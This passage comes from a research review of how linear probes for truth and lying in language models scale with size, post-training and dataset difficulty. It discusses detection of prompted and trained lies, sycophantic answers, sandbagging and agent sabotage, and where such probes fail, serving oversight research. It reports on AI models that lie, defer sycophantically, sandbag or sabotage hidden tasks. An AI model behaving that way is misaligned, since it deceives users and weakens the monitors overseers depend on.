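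The 7B model's rise from 0.105 to 0.111 also suggests that further training doesn't always help, but this is a small change in one model, and the 32B results do not include the corresponding checkpoint.

### Post-training

The size laws describe base models, but most people use post-trained ones. Wu and Wei compared the two at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, using the last-token probe and up to 100,000 labels. The post-trained model had 13% to 40% lower error at every size. Error fell with size at a similar rate in both, with an α of 0.30 for the post-trained models and 0.27 for the base models.

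OLMo-3 gave a similar result. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.111 before post-training to 0.096 after it in the 7B model, and from 0.072 to 0.062 in the 32B model. Almost all the improvement had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns from example answers. Later training on preferences between answers, and the final step, changed the error by no more than 0.002.

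Post-trained models may gather information about the statement more reliably at the last token, which could explain the gain even if they encode no more facts. The last-token probe reads the prompt at the point where the assistant is about to reply, in a chat format that is much more familiar to post-trained models. The larger gains with few labels fit this explanation. At 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

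Post-training can also rotate the direction that a probe uses. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a direction for harmful requests rotated by up to 35 degrees, but the original probe's accuracy changed little. Wu and Wei trained a new probe on every model, so a rotation alone would not affect their comparison.

The result for Qwen3.5-27B may be a sign that improvement slows in larger models. Its error with a million labels was 0.036, compared with 0.032 predicted by the curve fitted to the base models from 0.8B to 9B. Only the post-trained version of the 27B model was available to probe. Qwen3.6-27B, a post-trained model from the next release, had an error of 0.037.

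A gap this small is within the normal scatter, since one of the four base models used in the fit lies 0.012 from the curve. The error is also well below the roughly 0.054 that the curve gives at 9B. If the measurement is exact, the slope from 9B to 27B would be about 0.36, compared with 0.47 across the smaller models. Improvement would then be slower, but still faster than in Qwen2.5.

The slowdown may be larger than it looks, though, because the 27B model is post-trained and the curve is for base models. If post-training lowered the error by 14%, as it did in OLMo-3, the base version would have an error of about 0.042, which is 0.010 above the curve but still within the scatter. Post-training may have had a different effect in Qwen3.5, and there's no way to tell without a base model at 27B or post-trained models at the smaller sizes.

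### Mixture-of-experts models

It is unclear where a mixture-of-experts model belongs on a size curve, because its total and active parameter counts differ. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. Its last-token error is 0.044, which corresponds to an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with about 13 billion parameters. The curve for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives an error of 0.028 at the total size and 0.089 at the active size. Gemma-4 26B-A4B has an error of 0.071, which corresponds to an ordinary Gemma-4 model with about 15 billion parameters.

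Plotting a mixture-of-experts model at its total size can make a steep improvement look like a plateau. Between the Qwen3.5 curve at 9B and the 35B mixture-of-experts model, the apparent slope is only about 0.14, less than a third of the slope for the ordinary models. The trend can even appear to reverse, since the post-trained Qwen3.5-27B has a lower error than the larger 35B-A3B base model. Those two models also differ in architecture and post-training, so comparing them isn't evidence about whether truth encoding worsens with scale.

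Using the active size creates the opposite problem, because the mixture-of-experts model then looks unusually good. Neither total nor active size predicts which models have lower error across families. Kimi-Linear has 48 billion parameters in total and an error of 0.092, while Nemotron-3 Nano has 30 billion and an error of 0.058. Both use about 3 billion parameters at a time. Two models are too few to establish a general rule for converting a mixture-of-experts model's size to an equivalent ordinary size, and the conversion might change with the number of experts.

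### Evidence beyond 72B

The 72B limit is due to model availability. Few developers still release ordinary base models at several sizes, and only three of the five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4) have four or more sizes. Some studies cover larger models, but they measure how well lies or deception can be detected, and many of the models are post-trained mixtures of experts.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers told each model to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, and kept only questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The researchers measured capability with an index of benchmark scores. This avoids having to count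 parameters in mixture-of-experts models, but it doesn't show how quickly detection improves with size.

A positive rank correlation can also coexist with a plateau. Suppose scores always rose with capability among the weaker half of the models, and the stronger half all scored higher than the weaker half, but in random order. The correlation would still be about 0.88, higher than any of the four that Cooney and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence that detectors generally work better on more capable models, but not that improvement continues among the most capable ones.

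Cooney and colleagues' scores also depend on each detector's threshold. For three of the four detectors, including both activation probes, they chose a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, then measured accuracy with equal weight on lies and honest answers. A detector could separate lies from honest answers better in a larger model without scoring higher, if the threshold suited the new data less well.

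*Telling FIBS* (2026) allows comparisons within families at larger sizes. It covers nine models, including Qwen3.5 from 2B to 397B and three sizes of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3. Four kinds of probe were trained on about 153,000 examples of true and false statements in context. One test measures how well the probes detect sabotage by AI agents carrying out a hidden task. Almost every probe improved with size in both families, and most exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 on the largest models. The smallest model in each family scored far below the others, so much of the improvement came between the smallest model and the next size up.

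Two other tests in *Telling FIBS* leave too little room to measure further progress. In one, probes detect whether a model has abandoned its own answer to a multiple-choice question under pressure, and the probe with the clearest results was already near the maximum score at 9B. The other covers politically motivated falsehoods, where all four probes reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A flat curve above these sizes would be a ceiling effect.

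The sabotage test leaves more room for improvement, but its scores depend on the number of training labels as well as the model. On the largest model of each family, the probes were still improving as training examples were added, up to the full 153,000, so the gap between these models and the smaller ones might change with more labels.

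## For which kinds of statement does transfer stop improving or reverse?

Wu and Wei found their trend with model size on short affirmative facts, and results on other kinds of statement are more mixed. Transfer to negated statements improves with size. Transfer from plain facts to sycophantic answers, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user, is about the same in Llama base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Probes may lose accuracy faster on unfamiliar wording at 70B than at 8B. These results are too weak to establish a plateau or a reversal.

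Many well-known failures of transfer don't show how transfer changes with scale, because nobody compared model sizes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models and found that common probing methods give no reliable truth direction that transfers. This result is compatible with transfer improving, staying flat or getting worse as models get larger.

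The tests also differ in whether their labels mark false statements or lies. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, so a model that gives a wrong answer by mistake has not lied. A probe that detects falsehoods well may therefore do badly on lies, and that would not show that the model fails to encode truth.

| Test | What the labels mark | Models compared | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
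| Negated statements | Falsehood | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | Improves |
| Unfamiliar wording | Falsehood | Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | Steeper decline at 70B |
| Sycophantic answers | Lying | Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | Flat in base models from 8B to 70B |
| Answers under instructions to lie | Lying | Four families | Usually improves, with exceptions |
| Deceptive dialogues from different datasets | Deception by another model | Llama 1B to 8B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | No steady improvement |
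| Lies instilled by training | Lying | 27B only | Unknown |

### Negation and other logical changes

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and classes of animal. They tested each probe on negated statements from the same topic and counted the topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

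| Model | Successful topics, base | Successful topics, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The larger model did better in both generations. Llama-3.1-8B matched the older Llama-2-13B, and Mistral-7B did about as well as both, so general capability predicts the result better than parameter count does, as Bao and colleagues also conclude. They found a similar pattern for pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe scored above chance on both kinds of pair, but the "or" pairs were harder on three of the topics.

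The count of topics is a coarse measure, because a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 adds a success but a further rise to 0.95 adds nothing. The post-trained 70B model already has the maximum of six, so a larger model couldn't score higher. The zero for Llama-2-7B is also hard to interpret, because its probes may have had little truth signal to transfer. When Bao and colleagues looked for the layer that best separated true from false statements, this model had a clear peak only for Spanish translations.

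Bao and colleagues argue that failures on negation come from the model and not from the probe, since simple probes succeed once the model is capable enough. But the direction that Bürger and colleagues found for both affirmative and negated statements already exists in Llama-2-13B. And when Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes directly on negated statements, Llama-3.1-8B scored as well as it had on the originals. So negated statements can carry a readable truth signal even in models where transfer is incomplete. The improvement with size seems to come from closer agreement between the direction a probe learns from affirmative statements and the one it needs for negated statements.

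### Unfamiliar wording

The negation result was a small part of a study by Haller and colleagues, which measured how well probes work on statements that look unusual. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version, so a low score means that truth has become less linearly readable from the activations. It doesn't show that a direction failed to transfer.

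To measure unfamiliarity, they used perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. They fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means AUROC falls faster as the wording becomes less familiar. For comparison, they also tested the model's outputs by asking it whether each statement was correct and measuring the probability of each answer.

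| Dataset | Linear probe, 3B | 8B | 70B | Model's output, 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | −0.49 | −0.46 | −0.98 | −0.71 | −0.64 | −0.37 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −0.64 | −0.42 | −2.14 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.36 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | −0.77 | −0.87 | −1.42 | −0.79 | −0.78 | −0.73 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | −1.13 | −1.89 | −3.35 | −1.76 | −1.95 | −0.92 |

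The linear probe's slope was steepest at 70B on all four datasets, and a nonlinear probe gave the same pattern. The differences between 8B and 70B are uncertain, since each is only one to two standard errors for the linear probe. The nonlinear probe gave a clearer difference on the simple statements, where the slope was −0.43 at 8B and −1.53 at 70B, about three standard errors apart.

A larger model can have a steeper slope without losing more AUROC, because larger models usually predict text better and the same typos may raise their perplexity by fewer points. Suppose typos lower AUROC from 0.96 to 0.80 in two models, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 in the smaller one and from 12 to 28 in the larger one. The larger model's slope is then 2.5 times as steep, although both lost the same amount of AUROC. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardized, but a fully standardized slope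 with one predictor can't go below −1, so the scale of perplexity must still affect their slopes.

The output test is a partial check because it uses the same perplexity values. On the simple statements, the linear probe's slope was about 0.7 times the output's slope at 3B and 8B, but 2.6 times at 70B. A change in the perplexity scale would affect both slopes equally, so it can't explain the higher ratio. But the ratio could have risen because the model's outputs became more robust at 70B while its activations stayed as they were. Each model's AUROC on the same altered statements would answer the question more directly than the slopes do.

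Lack of knowledge probably isn't the main cause of the decline. When Haller and colleagues restricted MMLU to questions that the 8B model answered correctly, the probe scores were higher than on the full set but fell at nearly the same rate.

The size comparison excludes the 1B model because its AUROC on the original simple statements was only 0.59, compared with 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for the larger models. A score of 0.59 can fall only 0.09 before it reaches chance, so a flat slope would falsely suggest robustness. This is sensible, but the low score may not apply to the activation probes. The 1B model's slope on the simple statements was only −0.12 for its output but −0.47 for its linear probe, almost the same as for the 3B model's linear probe. If the 1B probe did start higher, the linear slopes were roughly constant from 1B to 8B and steepened only at 70B.

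Other families don't show the same change, so the evidence for a reversal comes from one 70B model. The linear probe's slope on the simple statements was −0.69 in both OLMo-2 7B and 13B, and close to zero in Gemma-3 4B and 12B.

### Common misconceptions

A real reversal is plausible on common misconceptions. Language models learn from what people write, and on plain facts most people write the truth, so a probe trained on such facts could learn to detect either truth or popular belief. The two differ on misconceptions, where a probe that detects popular belief would tend to label false statements as true. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture the overlap between truth and popular belief.

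The earlier calculation for number comparisons also applies here, with popular belief in place of number order. If *a* is the strength of popular belief relative to truth, a mass-mean probe trained on plain facts separates true statements from misconceptions in proportion to 1 − a². The probe ranks true statements above misconceptions when *a* is 0.8, but below them when *a* is 1.2. A reversal would occur if *a* rose past 1 as models got larger. It might rise because larger models reproduce what people say more accurately, or fall because they learn more from the many texts that correct misconceptions.

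Haller and colleagues come close to testing this with TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that people often answer wrongly. The linear probe's slope went from −0.42 at 8B to −2.14 at 70B, the largest proportional change of the four datasets. But they trained the probes on TruthfulQA, so a probe could learn which popular answers the dataset treats as false. The slope also describes how scores change with wording, so a model could have a steep slope and still rank the original misconceptions correctly. A direct test would be to train a probe on plain facts, apply it to misconceptions, and repeat this for several sizes of one model family.

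Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran a similar test on models' outputs instead of their activations. They gave each model examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then asked it to judge misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned from the examples to judge claims by whether they sound true would get the test claims wrong.

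When OLMo-3 models were tested at many points in pre-training, their performance jumped up and down between nearby checkpoints, although their scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. In a related test with arithmetic questions, the 32B model's accuracy went from 81% to 0% and back to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training. Across the tests, larger models generalized more often but still showed these jumps on harder tasks.

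Outputs can change without a matching change in the activations, so this isn't evidence of a reversal in truth encoding. But it does make comparisons between single models riskier. If probe scores on misconceptions jump in the same way, a 32B model could score below a 7B model only because its training ended when the score happened to be low. Testing several checkpoints of each size would reveal this.

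There is also some evidence that models encode belief and truth separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe separating falsehoods people in an earlier era believed from falsehoods they rejected had a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. If current misconceptions work the same way, a truth probe would not necessarily classify popular misconceptions as true. Old beliefs may be an easier case because modern texts usually describe them as mistaken. The same study reports AUROCs of 0.99 for a truth probe in Qwen3-8B and 0.92 in Llama-3.3-70B after a change of prompt format, but these models come from different families, so the lower score at 70B is weak evidence about the effect of size.

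### Sycophantic and expectation-inverted answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a wider range of material. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. For example, one trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

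The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They labelled the model's second answer a lie if it switched to the user's answer, and honest if the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

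A switched answer can be true if the model's first answer was wrong. But the results were similar when the data included only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every switched answer was false. Labelling some true answers as lies therefore doesn't fully explain the poor transfer. Even the false answers may not all be lies, because a model that defers to a physics professor may have changed its assessment of the answer.

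For the expectation-inverted set, the researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then supplied true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because these went against the user's request. A probe that tracked factual truth would score near 0, and one that tracked compliance with the request would score near 1. The probe's score of 0.55 suggests that it tracked neither very well. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types of ordinary statement. It had apparently learned something about factual truth, but the labels had reversed the sign. Many people would not call a true statement a lie, so this failure is weak evidence about truth encoding.

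#### Why a probe trained on everything still works

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, and it performed well on every kind of statement, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of statement fail to find it.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation for a statement of kind *k* is

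h = t · (g + a·sₖ) + noise,

where *t* is 1 for honest or true examples and −1 for the rest. The direction *g* is common to all kinds, *sₖ* belongs to one kind only, and *a* is the strength of the specific part relative to the general part. All these directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A mass-mean probe trained on kind 1 finds g + a·s₁. On kind 2, only *g* helps it, while *s₁* adds noise. Its AUROC there is

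Φ(√2 / √(1 + a²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *a* at 5, this is 0.61, although the probe is almost perfect on its own kind and *g* alone would score 0.92 on both. Poor transfer and a good general direction can therefore exist in the same model.

But a joint probe can also succeed when there is no general direction. If *g* is absent, training on seven kinds of statement gives the sum of seven specific directions. With *a* at 5, that sum scores above 0.99 on each of the seven, because each kind activates its own part. Only testing the probe on a kind left out of training can distinguish the two cases. The score on the new kind rises from 0.61 after training on one kind to 0.75 after training on seven if *g* is present, but stays at 0.5 if *g* is absent.

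Ying and colleagues mention this possibility to explain why their general direction was poor at changing a model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding most of the specific directions made correct answers slightly more probable relative to wrong ones, but adding the general direction had the opposite effect.

They also found that the ordinary angle between two probe directions is a poor guide to transfer. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular, including some that transferred almost perfectly. An angle that gives more weight to the dimensions in which activations vary most explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Studies that use ordinary angles to compare truth directions across model sizes could therefore find a loss of generality that transfer scores would not confirm.

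#### Comparing sizes and stages of training

The low scores come mainly from one 70B model, but Ying and colleagues also compared transfer from ordinary true and false statements to sycophantic lies in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The two larger sizes had the following AUROCs.

| Llama model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

In the base models, probe error was 0.26 at both sizes. If it had fallen as steeply as it does for plain facts in Qwen2.5, it would have reached about 0.16 at 70B. This is one of the better candidates for a plateau in transfer, but equal scores at only two sizes are weak evidence. The test questions also differed between the models, because each was tested on its own sycophantic answers. If the 70B model gave sycophantic answers mostly to harder questions, its test may have been more difficult.

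Post-training made much more difference than model size. It lowered AUROC by 0.15 at 8B and 0.12 at 70B, whereas Wu and Wei found that it improved probe scores on plain facts. A post-trained model can therefore have better linearity on facts but worse transfer to sycophancy. The decline also appeared in the 3B Llama model, but in Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B it appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

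### Answers under instructions to lie

Cooney and colleagues found a positive trend across 31 models, but it doesn't hold at every step within families. One of their two activation probes, Apollo, is trained on true and false facts paired with instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other, Did-You-Lie, uses the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, for families with at least two ordinary models.

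| Model | Apollo | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Both probes did worse on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-14B. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied examples of deception, its score still fell, from 0.84 to 0.75. The reversal on these measures therefore doesn't depend on a single probe. But the two models have the same score on the capability index the researchers used, so the larger one may not be more capable in the relevant sense. The score of a detector based on the model's answers to unrelated questions rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.78.

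The result can depend greatly on the probe. Gemma-4-31B has the highest Apollo score in its family and the lowest Did-You-Lie score. The model evidently encodes something that distinguishes its lies from its honest answers, so the drop in its Did-You-Lie score can't mean that this information has disappeared. AUROC for each model would show whether the drops come from worse separation or a badly placed threshold.

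### Deceptive dialogues from different datasets

The earlier test of deception probes on small Llama models also measured transfer, and added Gemma-2 at 2B and 9B. It used three datasets of honest and deceptive dialogues: role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, their average AUROC across 30 tests was only 0.468.

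This average combines results near chance with some strongly reversed ones. Probes trained on role-playing gave the following AUROCs on sandbagging.

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.205 (1B) | 0.221 (3B) | 0.157 (8B) |
| Gemma-2 | 0.186 (2B) | n/a | 0.273 (9B) |

Without these five results, the average is about 0.52. In Llama, linearity improved from 1B to 8B, but this form of transfer did not. This size range is too small to show whether large models plateau, and Gemma-2 moved in the opposite direction.

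The two datasets also differ greatly in format. Role-playing consists of free-form conversations and sandbagging of multiple-choice answers. A probe trained and tested on sandbagging reached at least 0.99 even on the 1B model, which suggests that some superficial feature predicts the labels. A probe trained on one dataset could rank examples from the other in the wrong order if such a feature has opposite meanings in the two.

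A 70B model wrote the dialogues, and the five smaller models only processed the text. A deceptive label therefore describes the 70B model's behavior, not that of the smaller model reading the dialogue. At most, the probes measured whether the smaller models encode deception in another model's text.

### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues also tested 13 models that they had trained, starting from Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, to hide something. One assumes that the user is female and adapts its French grammar accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Detection was much worse for these trained lies than for prompted ones.

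| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

By balanced accuracy, the Apollo probe is close to useless on trained lies, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranks lies above honest answers more often than not. Much of the loss therefore comes from the threshold. Training isn't the only cause, since the probe also did badly, with an AUROC of 0.68, on an ordinary model prompted to hide the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on those prompted lies, so its decline on the trained versions is better evidence that training makes lies harder to detect.

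These models all have 27 billion parameters, so they can't show whether detection of trained lies improves, levels off or gets worse with size. Comparing them with the 31-model trend contrasts two ways of producing lies.

Models trained in this way may also not be lying. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still encode that the sky is blue, which would make the statement a lie. But it could instead have come to treat green as correct, or have learned a fixed response without encoding any conflict. In the last two cases, a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement is correct but is scored as wrong, because the dataset labels the statement a lie.

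A review of seven earlier families of models trained to deceive found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to hide. In several cases, the developers had checked only that the deceptive behaviour occurred. One model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male in 23% of test cases.

Cooney and colleagues looked for the hidden belief in the reasoning their own models wrote before an answer. They then tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translations that depend on the speaker's gender. The Qwen3.6 version used the intended gender in 78% of these cases and the Qwen3.5 version in 60%. These checks provide better evidence than the behaviour alone, but they favour beliefs that appear in written reasoning. A separate language model that read this reasoning detected the lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because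 the researchers had selected examples in which the belief was visible there.

The checks are also somewhat circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. To compare models of different sizes, researchers would have to repeat the checks on each one, because the same training might produce a lie in a large model and only a fixed response in a small one.

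## Do easy datasets hide the trend?

An easy dataset can make a real improvement look like a plateau, because a probe that is nearly perfect on a small model has little left to gain on a larger one. How much of the improvement disappears depends on the score, the number of test statements and the share of wrong labels. A ceiling effect is a good explanation for flat results near an AUROC of 1, such as those from one test in *Telling FIBS*, but it doesn't explain the flat trend that *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found well below 1.

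### Bounded scores

Because AUROC can't exceed 1, a steady proportional fall in probe error looks like a slowdown on an AUROC plot. The table shows this for the curve Wu and Wei fitted to the Qwen2.5 models, with model size quadrupling from row to row.

| Parameters | AUROC | Gain in AUROC | Probe error | Log₁₀ of probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.853 | n/a | 0.147 | −0.83 |
| 4B | 0.891 | 0.038 | 0.109 | −0.96 |
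| 16B | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.081 | −1.09 |
| 64B | 0.940 | 0.021 | 0.060 | −1.22 |

The gain in AUROC falls by almost half over the three steps, but the logarithm of the error drops by 0.13 at each step. Wu and Wei plotted their measurements both ways. Their AUROC rises from 0.82 at 0.5B to 0.944 at 72B, and the curve flattens as it approaches 1. Plotted as log error, the same results lie close to a straight line that accounts for 94% of the variation.

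AUROC can make the faster of two improvements look slower. For the same probes and models, detecting harmful requests was easier than detecting truth. Between 7B and 72B, the fitted error falls by 61% for harmful requests, from 0.023 to 0.009, and by 39% for truth, from 0.095 to 0.058. But AUROC rises by only 0.014 for harmful requests, compared with 0.037 for truth.

The argument about metrics began as an explanation for sudden jumps. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that some abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger models because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 gives a correct answer 3% of the time. At 0.7 this becomes 17%, and at 0.9 it becomes 59%, so steady progress on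 single tokens looks like a late jump. Wu and Wei apply the same reasoning to a score that flattens out.

Changing the measurement scale can't create or remove a plateau in the strict sense, because AUROC rises whenever probe error falls. It can only make an improvement so small that it disappears in rounding or noise. But whether improvement is slowing down does depend on the scale. If the probe's scores for true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROCs in the table correspond to gaps of 1.48, 1.74, 1.98 and 2.20 standard deviations between the two averages. The gap grows by 0.26, then 0.24, then 0.22, so improvement slows slightly by this measure. It is perfectly steady in log error, and neither scale is uniquely correct.

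### Small test sets

Plotting log error doesn't help if the test set has too few statements to measure a small error. An accuracy of 98% on the 354 Spanish translations of Marks and Tegmark means about 7 mistakes, and 99% means 3 or 4. The standard error at 98% is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 354) ≈ 0.0074,

or 0.7 percentage points, which is most of the difference between the two scores. If two models really had accuracies of 98% and 99%, a standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in five.

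This chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test. Researchers often aim for 80%, which would require

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.01) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

statements per model if the samples are independent. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. None of the eight template datasets that Marks and Tegmark built is that large, as the biggest has 1,980 statements. Two of the datasets they took from other sources are large enough, but using them would probably add wrong labels, since some of the statements are ambiguous.

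Testing both models on the same statements can reduce the number of statements needed, because those that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If the larger model corrects half of the smaller model's mistakes and makes no new ones, about 800 statements are enough. If it corrects three quarters of them but makes new mistakes on 0.5% of the statements, about 1,600 are needed. Even in the first case, 354 statements are too few, because a significant result would need at least six changed verdicts, all in the larger model's favour, and the expected number is 3.5.

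Perfect scores have the same problem. A probe that makes no mistakes on 354 statements could still have a true error rate of about 0.8%. Two models with perfect scores could therefore have true error rates of 0.8% and 0.1%, an eightfold difference.

Wu and Wei used 36,000 test examples for each task. At an AUROC of 0.94, that gives a standard error of about 0.001 if the statements are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because many statements share a relation, such as birthplace or spouse. But every model was tested on the same statements, so the Qwen2.5 models' deviations of up to 0.012 from their fitted curve probably reflect differences between the models or their probes more than the choice of test statements.

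### Wrong labels

Wrong labels in the test set put a limit on the score that even a perfect probe can reach. Suppose the classes are balanced and a share *e* of the labels is flipped at random. AUROC compares one example labelled true with one labelled false, and there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The probe ranks the pair wrongly with its true error, E.
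- Both labels are wrong, with probability e². The correct ranking now counts as an error, so the probe is marked wrong with probability 1 − E.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). Both examples then belong to the same real class, and the probe is marked wrong half the time.

Adding these up gives

observed error = (1 − e)²E + e²(1 − E) + e(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)E.

The same formula applies to the error rate of a classifier scored by accuracy. With 2% of the labels wrong, a true error that halves at every step looks like this:

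| True probe error | Observed probe error | Fall from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0.058 | n/a |
| 0.020 | 0.039 | 33% |
| 0.010 | 0.030 | 24% |
| 0.005 | 0.025 | 16% |

The true error falls by a factor of eight, but the observed error falls by a factor of only 2.4. The observed error still flattens out on a log scale, because it approaches 0.02 instead of zero.

A researcher who knew the exact share of wrong labels could solve the formula for E, but near the limit the result is very sensitive to that share. If the observed error is 0.030, the probe's true error is about 0.015 when 1.5% of the labels are wrong but only 0.005 when 2.5% are wrong, a threefold difference.

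The formula also limits how many labels can be wrong at random, since the observed error can't fall below *e* except by chance. The lowest truth error among the models discussed earlier is 0.036, for Qwen3.5-27B, so at most about 3.6% of the labels in Wu and Wei's truth dataset can be wrong at random. If 2% were, Qwen2.5's actual error would have fallen from 0.167 to 0.038, instead of from 0.18 to 0.056, and the slope between the smallest and largest models would be 0.30 instead of 0.23. So if the dataset has random label errors, truth encoding improves faster than the published curve shows.

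The flattest slopes in the study come from judging whether content violates a given policy, a task whose labels are probably less reliable. The labels combine human votes, lists of categories and judgments by language models. In Gemma-4, the slope is 0.04 for this task and 0.335 for truth. Wu and Wei suggest that noisy labels are one reason their curve fits this task less well, and noise could also flatten the slope. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when they fitted a curve with a constant error term to this task in Qwen2.5, the constant was only 0.002, with an interval reaching 0.023.

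Label errors don't always create such a limit. A second model checked the dataset of harmful requests and flagged at least one label in 5.26% of the pairs, or at least 2.6% of all labels. If the flagged labels were all wrong at random, the error couldn't fall below 0.026, but the fitted curve reaches about 0.009 at 72B. Most of the flagged labels must therefore be right, or wrong in a consistent way that the probe learned from the training data.

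Label errors concentrated in difficult statements can produce a false reversal. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 statements, 960 are easy and correctly labelled, and 40 are obscure, with 25 of those mislabelled. A small model's probe classifies the easy statements correctly and performs at chance on the obscure ones, so it scores about 98.0%. A larger model's probe classifies all 1,000 correctly but scores 97.5%, because the 25 wrong labels count against it. This reversal requires more than half of the obscure statements to be mislabelled, which is unlikely in a whole dataset but possible among the few statements that still separate the best models.

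### Public datasets

Before building their own data, Wu and Wei checked whether existing safety datasets could show how probes improve. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B with 26 public datasets. They excluded a 27th, about sycophancy, because it used a single template and had 53.6% label leakage between its training and test sets.

They also measured how well a simple classifier could predict the labels from counts of words and neighbouring word pairs alone. This gave usable scores for 14 of the 26 datasets. The probe results below come from the all-layer probe and cover those 14 datasets.

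| Measure | Result on the 14 datasets |
|---|---|
| AUROC from word counts alone | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Probe AUROC with 32 labels | median 0.90; at least 0.90 on 7 datasets |
| Probe AUROC with the most labels available | 0.898 to 1.000 |
| Most labels available | 31,623 or fewer |

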